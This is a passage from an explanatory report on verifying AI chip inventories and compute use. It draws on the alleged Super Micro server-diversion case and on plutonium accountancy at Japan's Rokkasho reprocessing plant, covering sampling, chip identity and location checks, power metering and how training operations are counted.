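| Take one chip from each server | 1,000 | 37 | Whether all eight chips are present |
| Swap every chip in a server for one that is 10% slower | 1,250 | 30 | How fast each chip runs |

Subtler methods of cheating need more false servers to yield the same gain, so inspectors can catch them with a smaller sample, but each check takes longer. Inspectors cannot know in advance which method a cheat has chosen, so they would combine all three checks by looking quickly at 296 servers, counting the chips inside 37 of those, and testing the speed of 30. Replacing good chips with slightly slower ones looks unattractive because the cheat would have to find 10,000 of them, though it would make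 more sense for someone who already had a stock of older hardware.

### The Super Micro case

The empty shell is the crudest of these methods, and US prosecutors say that smugglers used a version of it on a very large scale. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to send servers to China in breach of US export controls. The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

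In the scheme alleged by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia used false documents to order servers from Super Micro as though for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, then sent to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The buyer allegedly purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The chips inside included Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

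As the orders grew, Super Micro's own compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers. To get through the inspections, the group allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of Super Micro's servers. The real ones had already gone to China. The dummies were on display when Super Micro carried out an audit in August 2025. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported from the indictment that Sun once supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was away from the site, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for.

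In December 2025 the US Commerce Department did its own check, called a post-shipment verification, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by unpacking some of the same dummies, removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and sticking them on the dummies and their boxes. They then packed the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Sun allegedly made false statements to the department's officer during the inspection.

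Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial will not begin before March 2027, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The allegations against Liaw and Chang therefore remain unproven.

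Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Gerut (*Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, 2026) reported that an inquiry led by the company's board found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut also reported that the company has received subpoenas from a grand jury and US regulators. In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people, two of them from Super Micro and one from Nvidia, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

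If the allegations are right, a good ledger would not have exposed the scheme by itself. The manufacturer's shipping records would have matched the buyer's receipts, and an inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers would have found what the records listed. A larger sample would not have helped, because even checking the labels on all of the dummies would have revealed no discrepancy. A label does not prove a server's identity, since someone with a hair dryer can move it to another server in a few minutes.

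Labels that tear when peeled off are harder to move to another chip, but a forger could still print new ones, so the evidence of identity has to come from the chip itself. The inspector also has to collect that evidence in person, because photographs chosen by the inspected party are just another declaration.

### Tests of function, identity and location

The simplest improvement is to open the case, which exposes an empty shell and lets an inspector count the chips. It will not expose a good replica with dead boards inside, so the next step is to switch the server on. A server that starts up and lists eight accelerators is much harder to fake than a metal box, but the operator may have altered the software to list chips that are not there. Inspectors can reduce this risk by starting the server from their own drive, although the low-level software built into the hardware would still be the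 operator's.

A benchmark, which is a standard task with a known amount of arithmetic, tests whether the chips can do the work. An H100 needs at least 51 seconds to complete 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations, and a chip with a third of its peak rate needs at least two and a half minutes, whatever its software reports. The inspectors should choose the input numbers on the spot so that nobody can prepare the answers, and unplug the network cables so that the server cannot pass the job to a faster machine. They should also test memory speed to tell an H100 from an H200.

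A benchmark result is a lower limit on a chip's speed, because an operator can slow a chip down for the test but cannot speed it up beyond its peak. Benchmarks are therefore useful for detecting whether good chips have been replaced with worse ones, but much less useful for detecting powerful chips passed off as permitted weaker ones. A benchmark also doesn't show *which* chip did the work, so an operator who had sold 1,000 H100s could pass with 1,000 others borrowed from another site.

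To confirm that a chip is the one listed in the ledger, inspectors need it to have a cryptographic identity. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and keeps a record of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's record. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply is useless. The inspector then looks up the chip in the ledger and checks that no other site has presented the same identity.

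A valid signature proves that the reply came from something holding the right key, which must be the chip if the key has never left it. The chip could still be in another country and replying over a network, so here too the inspectors need to unplug the server or have the chip sign the result of a benchmark they are watching. H100s already have a private key of this kind, but *Mechanisms to Verify* doubts that existing chips could keep it safe from the most capable states, and estimates that designing and testing more secure chips would take at least two years. This doubt matters less for ordinary smuggling, because extracting a key takes a well-equipped laboratory. Even an imperfectly protected key would have been a far greater obstacle than a sticker.

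An inspectorate can use the same key to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets its reply after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore and can't be in China. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. With several such computers in different places, the inspectorate can narrow down the area.

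The check locates the chip only to within a region, so it can't show whether the chip is in the right building. Some governments may prefer this because it reveals little and no inspector has to enter the site. But the check depends entirely on the key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and use the chip wherever they liked.

Chips already in use may not have to wait for a new design. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a small, secure processor that engineers could fit next to an existing chip. Both would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The added processor would hold the key and answer the location checks. It would take perhaps one or two years to develop, plus a year to produce and install. Installing it requires physical access to every chip, so the inspectorate would first need a sound inventory.

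### Power draw and chips that are not on the list

All these tests start from a chip on the ledger, so sampling can reveal that listed chips are missing but cannot find chips the operator left out. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to search the building, and electricity use is one of the better guides to where to look.

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 12,500 servers in the example would need about 125 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth, the whole site would draw 150 megawatts. If the main meter showed 165 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the extra 15, which would be enough to run and cool 1,250 more servers holding 10,000 chips.

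The declared servers will seldom all run at full power, which leaves room to hide others. If they averaged 70% of full power, they would draw 87.5 megawatts, and the operator could run another 3,750 servers before the total reached the expected 125 megawatts. Meters on each row of racks would close most of this gap. Inspectors could compare the sum of the row readings with the reading where the supply enters the building, and a difference larger than cooling and lighting normally need would suggest unlisted equipment. They would also have to look for generators and second supply lines, since a hidden room might have its own power supply.

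Like bulk accountancy, this comparison is limited by measurement error. An overall error of 1% at this site would be 1.5 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 125 servers, which is the number the inspectors wanted their sample to detect. Inspectors could therefore use power readings to find a hidden hall, but they might well miss a few hidden racks, and they would not find undeclared chips that were switched off.

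Low power use can be as informative as high power use. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought more than 8,000 servers, which would draw over 80 megawatts when running. A buyer who had installed them in leased data centres would have had electricity bills showing this, while one who claimed they were all still in boxes would have had to explain why such expensive machines were left idle as they went out of date.

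## How plutonium in process is accounted for at Rokkasho

Measurement error limits what inspectors can learn from a data centre's power meters, and it is also the central problem at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. A 1% error in the plutonium measurements would be about 66 kg a year at full output, roughly eight times the significant quantity of 8 kg. Japan Nuclear Fuel, which operates the plant, and the IAEA therefore planned to use near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), closing material balances every few days or weeks, partly from estimates, instead of once a year. NRTA makes a sudden theft much easier to notice but helps little against a slow one, so the IAEA added cameras, sensors and other checks.

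### From the fuel pond to the plutonium store

Used fuel arrives at Rokkasho as whole assemblies in heavy casks, which workers unload under water. At this stage the account is an item account. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a review for the US Department of Energy, describes the equipment that tracks the fuel from here on. Detectors in the unloading canals register the neutrons and gamma rays from everything that passes. Used fuel gives off both, but other reactor parts that arrive with it give off only gamma rays, so inspectors can tell the two apart. Inspectors can also tell which way an assembly was moving from the positions of the detectors. Six underwater cameras let them check that the casks leave empty, and 12 more cameras on the walls above monitor the pond.

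Each assembly is accounted for as an item until it reaches the shear, a machine that cuts it into short pieces. Cameras and radiation detectors track it to the shear, and the operator's own cameras can read its number just before the cut. The pieces fall into hot nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel and leaves behind the metal tubes that held it, known as hulls. From this point, the fuel is accounted for in bulk.

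The reactor's operator calculates how much plutonium each assembly should contain, but the first accurate measurement comes after the fuel is dissolved, in the input accountability tank. The gap between the reactor's figure and the plant's is called the shipper/receiver difference. Part of it is real, because a little plutonium stays in the hulls. Inspectors estimate that amount by counting neutrons, most of which come from curium, which also forms in the reactor. They assume that the ratio of curium to plutonium is the same in the hulls as in the solution, but Ehinger and Johnson report that specialists still disagree about whether that assumption is right.

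The input tank sits behind thick shielding, so the operator measures its contents remotely, by blowing air slowly down tubes that end at different depths in the liquid. The pressure needed to push out a bubble depends on the liquid above the end of the tube:

pressure = density × g × depth

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose one tube ends half a metre above another, and the pressures differ by 6,867 pascals. The density is then 6,867 / (9.81 × 0.5) = 1,400 kg per cubic metre. If the pressure at the lower tube is 41,202 pascals, the liquid above it is 3 metres deep. The operator converts that depth into a volume with a calibration table, made by adding known amounts of liquid to the tank. The operator then multiplies the volume by the plutonium concentration in a sample to get the mass of plutonium.

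From there the solution flows through tall columns, where pulses of pressure mix it with an oily solvent. The uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent, leaving most of the radioactive waste behind, and later stages separate the two metals. An evaporator concentrates the plutonium solution, which the operator measures again in an output tank. In the next part of the plant, the operator mixes plutonium with uranium and converts the mixture into a powder called mixed oxide, or MOX. Both the solution and the powder are bulk material. The powder moves through sealed glove boxes, and 142 neutron detectors on the boxes provide an estimate of how much plutonium is inside.

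At the end of the line, the plutonium can be counted as items again. The operator fills cans with MOX powder and puts three cans in each numbered canister. An instrument weighs the canister empty and full, counts its neutrons, and checks its gamma rays to confirm the mix of isotopes, while a camera reads the number. Detectors and cameras follow the canister to the store, where the IAEA applies two containment or surveillance measures at once so that inspectors rarely, if ever, need to measure it again. A stored canister is an item like an assembly in the pond, except that its recorded plutonium content comes from a measurement instead of a reactor calculation.

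Some plutonium leaves with the waste. The operator melts the most radioactive waste into glass, and another neutron instrument estimates how much plutonium a canister of the glass contains and confirms that the canister holds no liquid. Once the IAEA is satisfied that nobody could practically recover the plutonium, it ends safeguards on that material.

### How large a loss a yearly balance can reveal

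Takubo and von Hippel (2023), in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, give a figure from Japan's electricity companies for the plant's output. At its design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium. (The round figure of 8 tonnes, which is also common, assumes that used fuel is 1% plutonium.)

At Rokkasho, the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1% for a reprocessing plant (it is 0.5% for one that makes plutonium fuel) gives:

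σMUF = 0.01 × 6,600 kg = 66 kg

With the rounder figure of 8 tonnes, σMUF would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 1% error is a general expectation for plants of this kind, so Rokkasho's actual error could be larger or smaller.

To use σMUF, evaluators must choose an alarm level, the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) that will prompt an investigation. The false-alarm probability is the chance that MUF exceeds this level when no plutonium is missing, and the detection probability is the chance that it does so when a certain amount is missing. If the errors are normally distributed, MUF will be more than 1.645σMUF above its average 5% of the time. An evaluator who accepts a 5% false-alarm probability and worries only about losses would therefore set the alarm level at 1.645 × 66, or about 109 kg.

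Now suppose that someone takes exactly 109 kg. MUF will be 109 kg on average, but measurement error will push it below the alarm level half the time, so the detection probability is only 50%. To raise it to 95%, the loss has to be larger than the alarm level by another 1.645σ:

loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ ≈ 217 kg

This is about 27 significant quantities. If someone takes only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is about 6.4%, barely higher than the 5% chance when nothing is missing.

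Evaluators can't simply lower the alarm level to catch smaller losses, because that would cause more false alarms. After each one, the operator has to recheck records, repeat measurements and perhaps stop the plant, and a country that may have done nothing wrong comes under suspicion. With a false-alarm probability of only 1%, a loss would have to reach about 262 kg to be detected 95% of the time. Detecting an 8 kg loss 95% of the time with the original 5% false-alarm probability would require a σMUF of about 2.4 kg, or 0.04% of the plutonium passing through. During commissioning, the uncertainty in the *volume* of liquid in the 12 most important vessels was about 0.05%. That is excellent, but sampling and chemical analysis add further errors.

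The difficulty comes mainly from the size of the plant. Ehinger and Johnson report that a small German plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year. They put the capacity of Tokai, Japan's earlier reprocessing plant, at around 100 tonnes of fuel a year, which would yield about 800 kg of plutonium if the fuel were similar to Rokkasho's. The table applies the same 1% error to all three plants.

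| Plant | Plutonium per year | σMUF | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Tokai | about 800 kg | 8 kg | 26 kg |
| Rokkasho at full capacity | 6,600 kg | 66 kg | 217 kg |

At Karlsruhe, a yearly balance of this quality would nearly have been good enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity. Rokkasho would need measurements more than 20 times better to do as well.

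### Taking stock while the plant is running

A yearly balance is also too slow. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. A yearly balance might not reveal a January theft until December. Under near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), the operator takes inventory while plutonium is still moving through the plant.

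The operator picks a cutoff time and declares where all the plutonium was at that moment. Otherwise, movement between tanks would distort the total. Suppose the operator reads one tank at 10:00 and the next at 10:30, and 2 kg of plutonium flows from the first to the second in between. The inventory will count those 2 kg twice. Sensors that continuously record the liquid levels help, because the operator and inspectors can look up what each tank held at the cutoff even if they draw the samples a little later.

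At first the IAEA expected to verify the inventory monthly. But Rokkasho's automatic sampling system cannot take samples from many vessels at once, so inspectors could not collect enough around a single cutoff. They switched to smaller checks about every ten days, which need fewer samples each time. The cutoff also falls when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can verify and as little as possible in pipes and other equipment.

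The plutonium in the columns and the evaporator is harder to measure, because they run continuously and the amount inside them changes with the operating conditions. The operator has to estimate it with formulas. To develop and test these, Japan Nuclear Fuel built a scale model of the columns and another of the evaporator. Operators can stop a model to measure what is inside, but doing so in the real plant would interrupt production.

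An error in the formula matters little as long as the plant runs steadily. If the formula overstates the plutonium in a column by 1 kg at every cutoff, the error is in both the opening and closing inventories and cancels out. But if the flow changes between two cutoffs, the formula may be wrong by different amounts, and the difference will look like a loss or gain of plutonium.

A simplified example shows how much NRTA can improve detection. If Rokkasho processed its 6,600 kg of plutonium over 200 working days, about 330 kg would pass through every ten days. Suppose the error in measuring that flow is 1%, or 3.3 kg, and the error in each inventory is 3 kg. (The inventory error is an invented figure.) Treating the three errors as independent gives:

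σMUF = √(3.3² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.4 kg

A single ten-day balance would then have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 18 kg, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But 200 working days contain 20 balances, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, the evaluator would have to raise the alarm level for each balance to about 2.8σ, or 15 kg. A loss would then have to reach about 24 kg to have a 95% chance of detection.

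A loss of 24 kg is still three significant quantities, but it is far less than 217 kg, and the alarm would come soon after the loss instead of at the end of the year. This improvement applies to an abrupt loss, which falls within one ten-day period. If someone took the same 24 kg over the whole year, only 1.2 kg would be missing from each balance.

### Sequential tests

Evaluators look at the balances as a series to catch slower losses. A sequential test updates its result after each new balance, so several small discrepancies in the same direction can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

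One common version is Page's test, which keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each balance, the evaluator adds the new MUF to the score and subtracts a fixed allowance, which stops ordinary error from building up. A negative score is reset to zero, and a score above a set limit triggers an alarm. The table continues the example with invented MUF values, an allowance of half of σMUF (2.7 kg) and a limit of four times σMUF (21.5 kg).

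| Balance | MUF (kg) | Score (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 9 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 24.8 (alarm) |

None of the eight balances comes near the 15 kg level for a single balance, but together they trigger the test. With these settings, and if the balances were independent, a false alarm would occur about once every 336 balances, or roughly every 17 years. A steady loss of 5.4 kg per period would trigger an alarm after about eight balances on average. By then around 45 kg would be gone, which is a lot of plutonium, but a yearly balance would probably have missed it.

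Successive balances are not independent, because the closing inventory of one is the opening inventory of the next. If the operator overstates that shared inventory by 3 kg, MUF will be 3 kg too low in the first balance and 3 kg too high in the second. Before running a test, statisticians therefore use what they know about each instrument's errors to work out how the balances should be related, and correct for that relationship. They also have to choose which pattern of loss to look for, because a test that responds quickly to one large loss is usually not the best at detecting a long series of small ones.

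Page's test still cannot detect very small losses. Eight kilograms spread evenly over 20 balances is 0.4 kg per balance, much less than the 2.7 kg that the test subtracts each time. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive, but the evaluator would then need a higher limit to avoid frequent false alarms, and the test would take longer to respond.

### Errors that do not average out

Sequential tests work because random errors partly cancel over time. If the 3.3 kg flow error in the example were entirely random, the errors from 20 periods would combine to 3.3 × √20, or about 15 kg. If it were entirely systematic, as with a badly calibrated gauge, the total would be 3.3 × 20 = 66 kg, as in the yearly balance. Real errors are a mixture of the two, so NRTA can reduce only part of them.

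If measurements at the input tank were 0.5% too low, 33 kg of plutonium would enter the process unrecorded over a year at full capacity. An operator who knew about the error could remove 33 kg, and MUF would still average zero. No statistical test on the balances could detect the removal, because they would look the same as those of a plant with accurate instruments and no diversion.

Evaluators could instead notice that MUF has been, say, 1 kg too high in every balance for years, and attribute this to a badly calibrated instrument. They might well be right, and subtracting 1 kg from each new balance would make later changes easier to spot. But the correction would also hide a theft of 1 kg every ten days if it had been going on from the beginning.

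The remedy for systematic errors is to find their source by examining the instruments and how the operator uses them. At Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so each measurement missed a little plutonium in small particles of undissolved fuel. These particles passed through the plant into the waste. Ehinger and Johnson connect the filtering with both the shipper/receiver difference and MUF.

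Rokkasho had a similar problem with its input tank, the plant's most important vessel, even though the Japanese had built an exact copy beforehand to study it. The designers had sheathed the tank's air tubes to keep them steady. In tests before any radioactive material entered the plant, air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. The IAEA asked for a change, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. If nobody had noticed the fault, it could have distorted the plant's main input measurement for years.

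An operator could also introduce such an error by falsifying a calibration. The IAEA therefore took part in calibrating the vessels that mattered for its account, a little under 100 of the hundreds in the plant. For the most important ones, inspectors watched three complete calibration runs and recorded their own data. Repeating the work will be harder now that the cells around the tanks are closed.

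### The Tokai plant and its shortfall

Much of this approach comes from Tokai, where the IAEA first had to deal with a reprocessing plant of significant size running for long periods. Researchers began studying NRTA there in 1978, but the IAEA did not use it until 1991, when it began evaluating monthly balances with it. Inspectors found the software hard to use and often had to interpret its results.

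The operator also lacked reliable figures for the errors in its own measurements, so evaluators could not calculate σMUF properly. By 1987 the IAEA had listed 28 improvements that Tokai needed, including many that would have been easier to make before the plant was built. For example, adding an automatic sampling system that inspectors could trust proved too disruptive and expensive.

Tokai also shows how large a discrepancy can build up over time. In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. The shortfall was roughly 3% of the 6.9 tonnes that should have been in the fuel, or about 25 significant quantities. A few months later, the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the hulls and 29 kg to radioactive decay. It attributed the remaining 59 kg mainly to errors in the reactors' calculations.

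There was no evidence that anyone had stolen the plutonium, but the explanation relied partly on estimates made long after the fuel had dissolved, when nobody could measure it any more. Ehinger and Johnson likewise trace shipper/receiver differences to poor reactor calculations and poor control of material at the start of the process. Studies of Tokai's records found that the errors differed consistently between reactor types. The IAEA then developed a way to evaluate shipper/receiver differences using data from the fuel's manufacturer and the reprocessing plant, leaving out the reactor figures that it cannot verify.

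### Checking that the plant operates as declared

Ehinger and Johnson write that specialists had always recognised that the available measurements had "inadequate sensitivity and reliability" to detect the diversion of a significant quantity statistically. The IAEA therefore added a programme of checks at Rokkasho to give what it called assurance of "Operations as Declared". The aim is to look for signs of the activity that a theft would require, as well as for the missing plutonium.

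The plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. The main line includes pressure sensors on 92 vessels, and software compares their readings with the patterns expected in normal operation. If the operator declares a transfer of 1,000 litres between two tanks, the level in the first should fall and that in the second should rise by matching amounts. If only 950 litres arrive, the software raises an alarm. Someone stealing solution would therefore have to falsify several sets of readings consistently, even if the amount was too small to detect from the yearly MUF.

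Inspectors can also visit selected places at short notice, take random samples and look at operating records. The operator must declare what each waste stream should contain, including elements such as neptunium, americium and curium. If the operator secretly changed the process, the composition of the waste might change too, and a sample could show it.

The samples go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese inspectorate. Without it, the IAEA would have to dry small samples and send them to its own laboratory near Vienna. The on-site laboratory gives results of similar quality sooner, can work with larger samples, and leaves less opportunity for anyone to tamper with them on the way.

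These measures make undetected theft harder, but nobody can say by how much. An evaluator can calculate the probability that a balance will detect a loss of 50 kg, but has no comparable figure for 70 cameras or an unannounced visit. Inspectors also spend a long time reviewing camera images, even with better software, and Ehinger and Johnson think that simpler automatic sensors could have replaced some of the cameras. They consider well-trained inspectors in the plant the most valuable resource.

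### Trusting instruments that the operator also uses

Many of these systems are shared. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts met in a forum called LASCAR, funded largely by Japan, to discuss how the IAEA could safeguard such a large plant. They preferred inspectors to have their own instruments, but recommended sharing the operator's where money or space was short. Of Rokkasho's 92 vessels with pressure sensors, 12 have separate high-accuracy instruments for the inspectors. On the other 80, the system splits the signal from the operator's sensors and sends a copy to the inspectors' computer.

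Sharing a sensor saves money only if the inspectors can trust its readings. They need to authenticate the data, which means confirming that it came from the right instrument and that nobody has changed it since. At Rokkasho, the inspectors use sealed enclosures around equipment, protected cables and encryption. They also bring portable gauges to check the readings and compare data from neighbouring tanks.

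The IAEA normally withholds its measurements from both the operator and the state until it has received the operator's declaration. If the operator saw the IAEA's result first, it could adjust its declaration to match.

Samples need similar protection, because an accurate analysis doesn't help if the liquid came from the wrong tank. The plant moves samples in small containers through air-driven tubes at about 20 metres per second. Inspectors supply their own containers and have installed light sensors along the route. These record when each container passes and how long it takes, so inspectors should notice a detour or a stop.

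Most of the shared systems had few authentication features when the operator installed them, and adding these features later raised the cost considerably. For one instrument that measures waste drums, the IAEA decided that authentication was not worth the expense and used its own portable equipment. In hindsight, Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever possible, though they accept that the three will always have to share some because space in a reprocessing plant is limited.

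### The plant in late 2026

Rokkasho had not opened by late 2026. Construction began in 1993, and the operator planned to finish in 1997. It has since moved the date 27 times, most recently to the end of March 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant stands, has said that this date will "definitely be delayed" too, though in May the national government still said it had not changed.

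In June 2026, the operator finished explaining its detailed design to Japan's nuclear regulator, more than six months late. It expected to need another three or four months to prepare an amended application, and it was unclear when the review would end, according to the newspaper 埼玉新聞 in *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). A progress sheet from the end of July, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), shows that the operator was still preparing supporting documents for that application. In September, nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) described the country's policy of reprocessing used fuel as lacking a clear path forward.

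The plant has processed about 425 tonnes of real fuel in all, roughly half a year's work at full capacity. *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023) reports that the operator ran tests with real fuel between 2006 and 2008, and that these revealed technical problems. Jiji Press reports that trouble with the furnace that turns waste into glass stopped the tests for about three and a half years. Aomori Prefecture (2024) listed the test programme as about 96% complete in July 2024, with no fuel processed since at least April of that year.

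The IAEA's equipment has been through commissioning, but neither it nor NRTA has been through a full year of commercial operation at Rokkasho. The early years should be easier than the design figures imply. Under a plan described in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would process its first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028 and recover 0.6 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% error would then be 6 kg, less than one significant quantity. By the financial year 2030, the plant would process 400 tonnes of fuel and recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, and a 1% error would be 32 kg.

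## Measuring accelerator-hours and the operations they yield

Accelerator-hours are easier to measure than the plutonium at Rokkasho, because an electricity meter can show when a server is working. But many proposed rules limit the number of operations in a training run, and an accelerator-hour can yield very different numbers of operations depending on the software. An error of 20% is quite possible when converting a training run's accelerator-hours to operations, compared with the 1% that the IAEA expects when a reprocessing plant closes its material balance.

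### Metering each server

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting an electricity meter on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. An eight-chip server draws far less power when idle than at full load, so inspectors can set a threshold between the two and count the hours above it. The meter does not show how many of the eight chips were busy. To be cautious, inspectors could set the threshold low enough that one busy chip would push the reading above it, and count all eight as active whenever it is exceeded. This may overstate use but leaves little room to hide it.

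A site with 10,000 chips can use at most 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If its servers are active for an average of 648 of the 720 hours, the site uses 6.48 million accelerator-hours and leaves 720,000 idle.

Inspectors do not need a continuous record to get a good figure. They could take 10,000 readings from random servers at random moments. If 9,000 of them showed an active server, the estimate would be 90%, with a standard deviation of:

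√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

That is 0.3% of the ceiling, or about 21,600 accelerator-hours. The readings must either come at times the operator doesn't know in advance or follow a fixed schedule so frequent that slowing the chips down before each one would be impractical.

The meters need seals and cameras, and inspectors have to look for power cables that bypass the meters. The operator also worries that a meter could contain a hidden listening device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows two IAEA practices to address this. Inspectors read the meters' logs on site under the operator's supervision, and the operator may take apart a random sample of the meters. Measuring each chip instead of each server would be more precise, but might require redesigning the server to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

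Cloud companies already record accelerator-hours because they bill customers for them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable now, although they don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job in GPU-hours, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish how much went to research, customers and idle time. They think this basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade it. The evasions that worry them most include using someone else's computers and mislabelling research, neither of which a meter at the company's own site would reveal.

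### Utilisation and recomputation

A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second could do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. In practice it does fewer, because its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. In a training run, thousands of chips have to stop and exchange results. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chips may have to read most of the model from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word) while doing little arithmetic. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. An hour on this chip could therefore yield anywhere from fewer than 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations to about 3.2 × 10¹⁸.

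Utilisation also has two definitions. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. (FLOP stands for floating-point operation, the main kind of arithmetic that AI chips do.) Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats.

The repeated operations come mostly from saving memory. Each step of training begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes some data and makes a prediction. A backward pass then calculates how to change each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, which take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard some of them and recompute them when needed.

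For a large language model of the usual design, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token of data, and a backward pass about four, which makes six. If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chip does eight:

HFU / MFU = 8 / 6 ≈ 1.33

A run with an MFU of 40% would then have an HFU of about 53%. Most developers need to recompute less than this, so the ratio of HFU to MFU for a training run is usually between 1 and 1.33. Inspectors who confuse the two measures could be wrong by up to a third from that mistake alone.

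### How the EU tells developers to count

Developers in the European Union already have to estimate their operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two ways to work out the total. The first starts from the hardware:

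C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate per chip and U the average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10²³ operations.

The other way starts from the model. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

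C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. This formula needs no utilisation figure, and the developer knows both inputs exactly. It also counts only model operations, which fits the guidelines, because they let developers leave out recomputed activations. A developer who uses the hardware formula should therefore use MFU for utilisation, or the total will include the recomputed operations.

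Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. This margin matters near the threshold, because a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within it. A careless guess at utilisation can exceed the margin. If the image model's true utilisation had been 30% instead of 50%, the estimate would have been off by 40%.

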